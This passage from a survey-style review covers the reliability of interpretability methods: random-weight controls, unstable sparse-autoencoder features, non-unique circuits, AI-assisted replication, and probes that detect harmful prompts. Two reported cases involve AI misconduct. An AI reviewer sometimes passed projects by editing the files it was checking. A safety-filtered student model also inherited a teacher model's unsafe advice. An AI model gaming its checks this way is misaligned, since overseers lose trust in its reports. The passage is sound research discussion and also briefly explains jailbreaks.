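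The probably harmless-looking reason is that a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations. A review containing "awful" therefore looks different inside the network from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn which patterns go with which label. It does detect sentiment, but the network never learned to compute it. A fair test should therefore compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researchers propose training the same probe on many random networks and calculating:

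p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks tested)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If ten match it, p is 11/101, or about 0.11, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the score is not unusual enough to count as a finding. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, provided none of them matches the trained network's score.

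They tried this on three properties, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of trained BERT, but the test did not distinguish the trained network from the random ones on any layer. For parts of speech, it distinguished them only on the middle layers.

The third property was the location of places, which other researchers had used as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers randomised the layers of a small model, Pythia 160M, but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the model. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random layers this fell to about 38%, and with the trained layers it was slightly higher than that. By the last layers, the difference between trained and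 random was about 25 times the typical variation between random networks, so it was very unlikely to be chance. The model learns something about geography in its later layers, but much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings.

These experiments show that a probe's ability to read a property doesn't establish that the network computes it. They don't show that probes are useless or that BERT learns nothing about sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew towards its last layers. A method can also pass the random-weights test and still describe the mechanism wrongly. Researchers can get more specific answers by randomising a single block, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained version of the model.

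Researchers had found similar problems years earlier. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights and showed that heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to it could still look plausible. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, where a single neuron could appear to encode a concept when it did not. That is one reason the neuron descriptions published in 2026 needed testing on new text.

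Experiments that change activations can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that replacing activity along a chosen direction can switch on a pathway that is normally inactive. The output then changes as predicted, but not through the mechanism the model normally uses. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That reply is reasonable if the goal is control, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model works without intervention.

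### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the random-weights control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
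- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of each word it reads

In the last version, the same word gets a different vector every time it appears, so explanations should do no better than chance.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote an explanation. The language model was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those words had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 was chance and 1 was perfect.

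In the largest model, the trained version and the three with random weights had overlapping scores, while the version that read random vectors scored near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors were broadly similar for the trained and random weights. In smaller models, the random-weight versions scored lower relative to the trained version. Checks on some of the models with ten times as much training data, and with different dictionary sizes, gave similar results.

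Many features from random models respond to a single word. One fired on "tasks", whether the text was about earning cryptocurrency or about mitochondria. Its automatic explanation was broader, describing nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional context. An explanation like this can still score well, because anyone using it to predict when the feature fires will pick out the word "tasks".

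A little algebra suggests why features survive random weights. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of two features, **x** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂. Multiplying it by any grid of weights W gives:

W**x** = f₁(W**d**₁) + f₂(W**d**₂)

The directions have changed, but each feature is as strong as before, so an autoencoder can look for the new directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but they couldn't tell whether this or the preservation of existing features mattered more in transformers.

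They did find a difference when they used entropy to measure how many different words activate each feature. Entropy is 0 bits if a feature fires on only one word and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it tended to stay lower. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different words and still had explanations that worked.

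The study shows that an autoencoder can get a high average score without having found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture more in trained transformers than in random ones, and their entropy results suggest that they do. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also compared their trained one-layer model with a version that had random weights, and the scores did distinguish the two. In a 2024 study of models that play chess, autoencoders likewise found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

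So individual features can be real even if the average score is uninformative, but researchers who use this defence have to supply evidence about those features. One way is to change a feature and watch the model's behaviour, since a model with random weights has no sensible behaviour to change. For example, steering Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed that the feature affected what the model wrote, which a high explanation score could not have shown.

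### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

If autoencoders recover the features a network uses, retraining one should recover the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both had a dictionary of 32,768 items and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights.

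They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back into the reconstruction.

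Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. Comparing more runs matched more features, but slowly. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have known that the first feature existed.

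Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier GPT-2 results in which over 90% of features were shared. Those dictionaries were smaller and used an older design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older design was more stable than TopK, a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. They also found that agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee more reproducible features.

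Changing the dictionary's size causes a related problem. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that a dictionary's features are not canonical units of analysis, meaning that no single list of them is the right one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work as showing that features vary with dictionary size and that researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also describe how a second autoencoder, trained on the features of the first, can break them into more specific ones. Other research had found that if a dictionary has a feature for the word "lion", its feature for "starts with L" may stay inactive when "lion" appears. A researcher who looks only at "starts with L" would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

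These findings refute the claim that one autoencoder can list all of a model's features. This matters for safety because some researchers hoped to check such a list for anything related to lying. If each run misses some interpretable features, not finding a feature for deception is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one. The features that a run finds may still be useful for prediction or steering, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations.

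The best reply to the pessimistic reading comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar one. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The 75% figure may be higher partly because the dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 features, but the model and the part of it they studied also differed.

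The researchers then removed features to see which mattered. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features firing less often. Removing stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial details. Their automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

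Gerasimov and colleagues think the unstable features reflect different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen:

| First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

Both sets of directions span the same space, but the greatest similarity between a direction on the left and one on the right is 2/3. That is below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the two dictionaries count as sharing no features. Two results support this account. The regions covered by the unstable features in one GPT-2 dictionary closely matched those in others, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one dictionary worked about as well on another.

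The unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two regions that large must overlap, so the classifier is better evidence than the overlap. Even if the account is right, it supports only the region as a whole, and a label for one unstable direction may still describe an artifact of the random seed. A feature that contributes little to predictions on average could also matter a great deal in a rare, dangerous case.

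Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to make features more stable. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Stability doesn't replace the random-weights control, because two autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights could easily both learn a feature for "tasks".

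### Many explanations of one small network

Circuits have a similar problem, which researchers can study exhaustively only in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

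| x | y | At least one | Both | Only x | Only y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

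Researchers can interpret one neuron in several ways because its activations take more than two values. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows above. If researchers count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1. If they set the cut-off at 1.5, it detects whether both inputs are 1.

Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which they gave one step of the algorithm the value it would have had on a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the algorithm and the network still gave the same answer. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

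As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts partly exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with a redundant neuron added count as two, although few people would call them rival theories. The counts also miss some explanations, because the researchers considered only interpretations in which each logical step corresponds to a single neuron, and they skipped the bigger circuits in the larger experiments.

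*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if researchers remove either neuron, so A and B each look like a complete circuit. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help researchers choose between them, because both have the same structure.

Researchers can test which explanation is correct by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The real network then outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that includes only A. The correct explanation includes both.

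A safety team that believed circuit A produced a dangerous behaviour might remove it, but circuit B would still produce the behaviour. Having several valid descriptions is harmless only if they predict the same results from the interventions one intends to make.

Méloux and colleagues' findings refute the assumption that an explanation must be the only one if it passes the field's usual tests. They don't show that any particular circuit is useless, or that the network has no definite mechanism. Defenders can reply that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that such descriptions may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

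Another reply is that real models allow fewer explanations because they must use the same neurons for many tasks. Some evidence supports this. When the researchers trained small networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

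### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation like an estimate from a survey. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, such as "what would the model output if we set this neuron to zero?" They would also state which kinds of explanation they allow, such as circuits or probes, and how they measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error:

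error of an explanation = average difference between its answers and the network's answers

Researchers can report the explanation with the lowest error as the answer, but if several tie, they should report all of them. In the example with two neurons, asking only about the network's normal output leaves three circuits tied: A alone, B alone, and both together. Also asking what happens when one neuron changes leaves only the circuit with both.

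This makes some disputes easier to resolve, since two groups may have asked different questions about the same network. It also separates errors that need different remedies. Researchers can address variation between random seeds with more runs, but when competing explanations fit the results equally well, they need a new kind of experiment, because repeating the old one won't distinguish between them.

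Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm need not object, because they also need evidence that singles it out. Others might say that better methods will solve the problem without a general theory. The paper argues that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are already statistical remedies that researchers have adopted case by case.

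The proposal is a useful discipline but not a complete solution. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, although readers will at least be able to see the choice. In a large model, experiments that separate rival explanations may also be very hard to find, particularly if backup pathways activate only in certain contexts. The paper exempts exploratory work, in which researchers look for hypotheses rather than test them. That seems right, provided they don't later present the exploration as a test.

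### Which controls are routine in 2026

Some controls are well established. Researchers generally expect a claim about a mechanism to be supported by an intervention, such as an ablation, and not just correlation. Probing studies have used control tasks and limits on probe complexity for years.

Comparisons with random networks and across seeds are widely known but less settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field published in November, has sections on unstable features, non-unique explanations and control tasks for probes. It also proposes a common framework for evaluating claims, which suggests that the field has not agreed on one yet. A month earlier, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warned in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

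No one seems to have published a count of how many papers run each control, so it is too early to call random-weight baselines or stability tests routine. Papers often report even intervention-based measures as a single number with no margin of error. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues still complained that intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once and may affect similar inputs differently.

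The simplest controls, such as shuffling labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations, take little computation and don't require retraining the model, so computational limits are a poor excuse for omitting them. Training several large autoencoders takes much more computation, so a smaller stability test may be all that one can reasonably expect.

A reader of a new paper can look for the following:

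- The researchers run the same method on a network with random weights and report how much better the trained network does.
- They repeat the analysis with different seeds, data samples or dictionary sizes, and say which features or circuits reappear.
- They look for other explanations that pass the same tests, and report any they find.
- They change components inside the proposed circuit as well as removing those outside it.
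- They write down the explanation before testing it on new inputs, preferably from a different source.
- They say how many neurons, features or layers they examined, and how they chose the examples they show.
- They distinguish between information that is present in a network, information that it uses, and information that it computes.

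## Do published findings replicate and carry over to other models?

Controls help readers only if the code behind a paper matches its description. Reviewers seldom check this, often because they lack the time or computing power to rerun the experiments. A finding that can be reproduced in one model may also be absent from another. Several groups have recently studied both problems, in some cases using AI systems to do the checking.

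### Running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI reviewer that runs a project's code as well as reading its write-up. They gave it 30 interpretability projects:

- ten in which an AI agent tried to reproduce a known result, such as the indirect-object circuit
- ten in which an AI agent investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm
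- ten code repositories from human researchers' papers, including the one for ROME

The reviewer checked each project three times against a list of yes-or-no questions, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run. Some questions were about coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the researchers report any margin of error. Others were about reproducibility, such as whether the code runs and whether a fresh attempt, made without seeing the report, comes within 5% of the original numbers. A few were about whether the finding holds for new data or a new model.

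On average, the human-written projects passed 78.9% of the checks and the AI-written ones about 75%. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These failure rates exaggerate the problems, because a project with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would fail at least one 89% of the time. Some of the checks are also minor, such as whether the code repeats itself, and the AI agents often fixed a crash in the next block of code.

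A more serious problem was that 24 of the 30 projects, including four of the ten by human researchers, gave no adequate measure of uncertainty for their main results. The reviewer also found specific faults:

| Project | What the researchers reported | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting acronyms (AI agent) | A correlation score of 0.66 for the circuit | The agent had used only the first 20 examples, and the full set gave 0.72 |
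| Indirect object (AI agent) | Evidence that "strongly supports" the hypothesis | The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance |
| Unanswerable questions (AI agent) | An important circuit | Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components |
| Erasing concepts (human) | Results from probes and simulated attacks | The repository had no code for either |
| Tracking characters' beliefs (human) | Experiments on a causal model | The file for these experiments was invalid and would not run |

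Some of these faults could be found without running the code. The concept-erasing repository was visibly missing scripts, and the indirect-object report contradicted its own results. A score of 100% would have meant that the indirect-object circuit favored the right name as strongly as the whole model did, so its score of −4.2% means that it slightly favored the wrong one. The acronym project better shows what running the code adds, because its report didn't mention that the agent had used only 20 examples.

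Three of the researchers also checked the projects by hand with the same checklist, averaging 2.2 hours per project. Their verdicts agreed with the AI reviewer's more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues stopped the reviewer from running code, or let it see only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The humans found 87 problems. The AI reviewer found 67 of those, plus 51 that the humans had missed. One of the 20 it missed was a neuron's reported effect of +0.13, which came from a single translation task instead of the average over all the tasks.

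These results support running code as part of review, but they don't show how often published findings are wrong. Ten repositories are a small sample, and a missing script shows only that outsiders can't check a result. The AI agent's failure on the indirect-object task doesn't refute the 2022 circuit, since the agent may have done the work badly. Only one person judged each project, so it is unclear how often two humans would have agreed.

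### Testing a claim from scratch

Rerunning a paper's original code may repeat its mistakes. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by having AI systems design their own experiments. They chose 16 recent papers on nine topics and gave each system only the claim to test, without the paper or its code. They compared their own system, also called Mechanist, with Claude Code (a general programming agent) and AI Scientist (an earlier system for automated research).

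Three human experts graded each attempt. Mechanist scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for carrying out the experiments and 86.5% for analysis. These scores measure how well the system did the work, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A system could score highly even if its results contradicted the original paper, as long as it explained the difference plausibly. The study therefore provides evidence about how well AI systems can replicate research, but it doesn't give a replication rate for the field.

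AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software or unusual file layouts, and finished with a minimal experiment instead of a full replication. Claude Code handled such problems better but sometimes tested something other than the claim. In one experiment, it replaced the specified method for finding a steering direction with a different one. It also steered with a fixed strength, whereas Mechanist first tried different strengths on separate data. If steering fails at a fixed strength, it is unclear whether the claim is false or the strength was wrong.

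A successful AI replication is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even though the systems couldn't open the papers, the language models behind them may have seen some of the papers, or similar ones, during training. Bai and colleagues suspected something like this when their agent declared strong support for the indirect-object circuit despite its own results. Mechanist also scored lower on safety (67.4%) than on models that handle images as well as text (90.3%). Two AI judges, like the human experts, ranked Mechanist first, but they saw smaller differences between the systems. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice subtle errors of method more readily.

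Their own paper shows how hard it can be to repeat an experiment from its description. In one experiment, Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, then trained a second model only on the teacher's answers that passed a safety filter. The second model also became less safe. The teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to ask which is right.

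A better test of AI replicators would include some false claims, such as a paper's finding reversed or attributed to the wrong layer. If a system confirmed these as often as the real findings, its confirmations would not be evidence that a finding is true.

Researchers have sometimes found a better explanation by re-examining a result. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving networks that learn group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of these networks in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that includes them. The 2023 explanation would count as a failure in a simple tally of successful and failed replications, although later researchers kept much of it.

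### Finding the same mechanism in another model

In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that if different networks learn the same features and circuits, researchers could catalogue them in a kind of "periodic table of visual features". Otherwise they would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Trott argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) that the field still has no clear principles for predicting which findings will carry over to other models.

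It isn't obvious what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 1 in one model is no more likely to match head 1 in another than to match head 5. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond, and tests two of them on 1-back heads, a very simple kind of attention head that attends to the word just before the current one.

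| Kind of correspondence | Question | Result for 1-back heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do they do the same job? | Not tested beyond where they attend |
| Developmental | Do they appear at the same point in training? | Yes, approximately |
| Positional | Are they in similar layers? | Only to a limited extent |
| Relational | Do they work with similar components? | Not tested |
| Configurational | Do they occupy a similar region of the space of weights? | Not tested |

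Trott used nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The nine versions had the same design but different random seeds. For each head, he calculated how much attention it paid to the preceding word, on average:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(3, 2) is the share of the head's attention that goes from the third word to the second, and n is the number of words (strictly, tokens). If a head gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the preceding word in a four-word sentence, R is 0.8.

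In all four sizes, strong 1-back heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. They appeared slightly earlier in the larger models and attended more strongly to the preceding word there. The layer in which they formed varied more. In the smallest model, for instance, it tended to be layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These numbers are less impressive than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise steeply at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings can't carry over between near-copies of one model, there is little hope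 for more complex mechanisms.

Trott argues that whether findings carry over to other models would matter even if software could find the circuits in each new model automatically, because researchers would still need to describe how those circuits resemble and differ from one another. He adds that a theory that correctly predicted which models share a mechanism would itself be a sign of progress.

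Sparse autoencoders raise a related question, since training one for every model is expensive. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether an autoencoder trained on one version of Pythia 70M works on another version trained from a different random seed. The measure was explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (reconstruction error / variation of the activations around their average)

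The transferred autoencoders scored below 0 on reconstruction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation. Based on a common measure of similarity, they had seemed likely to work, because 98% of the features had a reasonably close match when McCann compared the dictionaries of autoencoders trained on different versions.

McCann's explanation is that the two networks represent similar things in coordinates that differ by a rotation. Suppose one network represents "the text is in Korean" by the direction (1, 0), and the other, rotated by 90 degrees, represents it by (0, 1). An autoencoder trained on the first network multiplies the second network's activations by (1, 0) and gets 0 even when the text is Korean. Rotating the activations back by 90 degrees first gives 1. McCann estimated the rotation for each pair of networks from a single batch of activations.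 The transferred autoencoders then scored between 0.85 and 0.99, almost as well as on the network they were trained on.

If the result holds up, researchers could reuse some of their work on one network to study another, and they would know that a popular measure of similarity can mislead them. But it is puzzling that the dictionaries matched so well before the rotation, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave hardly any direction close to where it started. McCann worked alone, and others need to confirm the result. All nine versions of Pythia had the same design and training data, so the experiment doesn't show that an autoencoder trained on one company's model would work on another's.

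Wang and colleagues report that Mechanist found an attention head in Pythia 1B that helps the model report what someone believes when that belief is false. Turning the head off reduced accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about the facts themselves stayed at 0.71. They also report finding similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, a separate family of open models. Strengthening the relevant heads improved accuracy by 15.3% in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 8.8% in one with 1 billion and 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion. The larger models may have had fewer mistakes to correct, but the trend suggests that an intervention may be less useful in a much bigger model.

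### What researchers have reason to publish

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao describes an incentive to avoid stricter tests. Suppose an earlier paper reported that a circuit recovers 90% of the loss under a lenient test. If another team then finds a circuit that recovers 90% under a much harder test, it has made real progress, but its headline number is the same. If the figure is only 70% under the harder test, the new result may even look worse. Gao says that few researchers want to publish results that seem no more impressive than earlier ones, and he proposes that the field value rigour more.

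Barez and colleagues add that researchers often present carefully selected examples and may leave out failures or the share of cases in which a method works. If Anthropic's team had published just its best attribution graphs, for example, readers wouldn't have known that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

Neither Gao nor Barez and colleagues count how many strict tests or negative results go unpublished, so the size of the problem is unknown. Established organisations have published some prominent failures as online posts, including Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and ARC's inability to explain its 432-parameter network. But such organisations can probably publish a failure more easily than a student who needs a conference paper.

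Reviewers also face a growing number of submissions. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. AI agents could make reviewing harder by writing more papers, especially since the agents in their study often reported success on weak evidence.

### Thresholds set in advance

One remedy is for researchers to decide what would count as success before they see the results. McCann tried this with a two-layer transformer of about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match. He set four thresholds. An explanation had to reproduce the network's outputs almost exactly and match its weights. It also had to predict the effects of replacing a component and of removing one, each with a correlation above 0.99.

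The explanation narrowly failed the output test, with an error 1.74 times the limit. McCann had set the limit beforehand, so he reported a failure. Otherwise, he might have called the match close enough.

The explanation passed the other three tests, but only trivially. McCann had built it from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. His original method for predicting the effects of interventions did badly, with predictions negatively correlated with the measured effects in three of five networks. He replaced it with one that mathematically must agree with the measured effects, apart from small rounding errors. He acknowledges that passing these tests is not evidence that the explanation is right. When he used the explanation to predict effects in separately trained networks, a test it could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. Setting thresholds in advance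 therefore does little good if researchers can later change what they measure without reporting the change as openly as McCann did.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers define the behaviour they want to explain, the criteria for success and the simpler methods for comparison before they begin. Researchers should then report failures and unexplained cases along with favourable results, and state how much of the model they examined. For example, they could say that they found no circuit for deception among the 10% of components that seemed most important, rather than claim that the model has none. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds can be arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

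AI reviewers could do some of this work faster. Bai and colleagues built one that usually took under half an hour to review an AI-written project and about an hour to review a human-written one, which took people more than three hours. It still needs supervision. In early runs it sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, and the researchers had to restrict its access to them.

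### A shared record of claims

According to Barez and colleagues, Lan and colleagues called in 2026 for a shared platform on which researchers could track and audit claims across papers. The survey describes such discussions as still largely conceptual. Entries could look something like this:

| Claim | Later check | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| A network adds numbers with a clock-like method (2023) | Other researchers trained similar networks (2023) | True of the original network, but many others use a different method |
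| An explanation of how networks learn group operations (2023) | Two further analyses (2024 and 2025) | Incomplete, and now part of a broader account |
| InceptionV1 stores a car feature among dog neurons (2020) | Cammarata looked for later neurons that use it (2026) | One of the original authors now rejects it |
| A model loses little without the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations (2026) | A pseudonymous author tested 23 open models (2026) | Does not hold for Gemma 3 models, which need a much larger share of their neurons |

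A table like this can't provide a replication rate, because researchers are more likely to recheck claims they already doubt. Its blank entries might be the most useful, because they would show which widely cited findings nobody has retested. Trott's categories could make the status column more precise. For example, an entry could record that a mechanism appears at the same point in training in another model but in a different layer.

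The platform would also give researchers a reason to run stricter tests, even when the results don't produce an impressive headline number. A team could update its entry after confirming an old circuit under harder conditions or finding that it no longer worked. The platform would need rules for deciding when a failed replication counts against a claim, since some of AI Scientist's attempts failed only because of missing software.

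## Do the methods beat simpler ones?

A finding can be true and replicate in other models but still be of no use to an engineer who has a simpler method that works better. In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with prompting, fine-tuning and ordinary probes on tasks with known answers, and the autoencoders usually performed worse.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published the experiment behind the failed prediction about probes described earlier. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible on easier problems if they would ever help with hard ones, such as detecting deception. They chose to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

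Jailbreaks make this task harder. These are additions to a prompt that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. A harmful prompt still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. The researchers also wrote harmless prompts that contained harmful text, for instance by asking how many words the text had. They trained the probes on some kinds of prompt and tested them on others:

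| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and one adversarial string of text | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless tasks with harmful text | Count the words, or ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms |
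| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

An ordinary probe can use any combination of activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training data. The team thought that a probe limited to a few dictionary features would be less likely to learn them.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If a probe gives three harmful prompts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

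The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used only the best dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used roughly 5 to 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

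The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. It ranked about 1 unfamiliar pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the original probe, because the autoencoder had discarded information that the task required.

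Lost information may be only part of the explanation. Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents meaningful ones, so limiting a probe to a few features would not favour the meaningful ones.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to clean the data on which the ordinary probe was trained. One autoencoder feature separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, since Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed clues like this before the final comparison. Otherwise the ordinary probe might have learned to look for question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

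This experiment alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other groups had reported similar failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and Apollo Research had found that ordinary probes detected deception better. The few successes mostly involved narrow tasks, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, tasks where they beat other methods should be easier to find. It made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

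### Probing across 113 datasets

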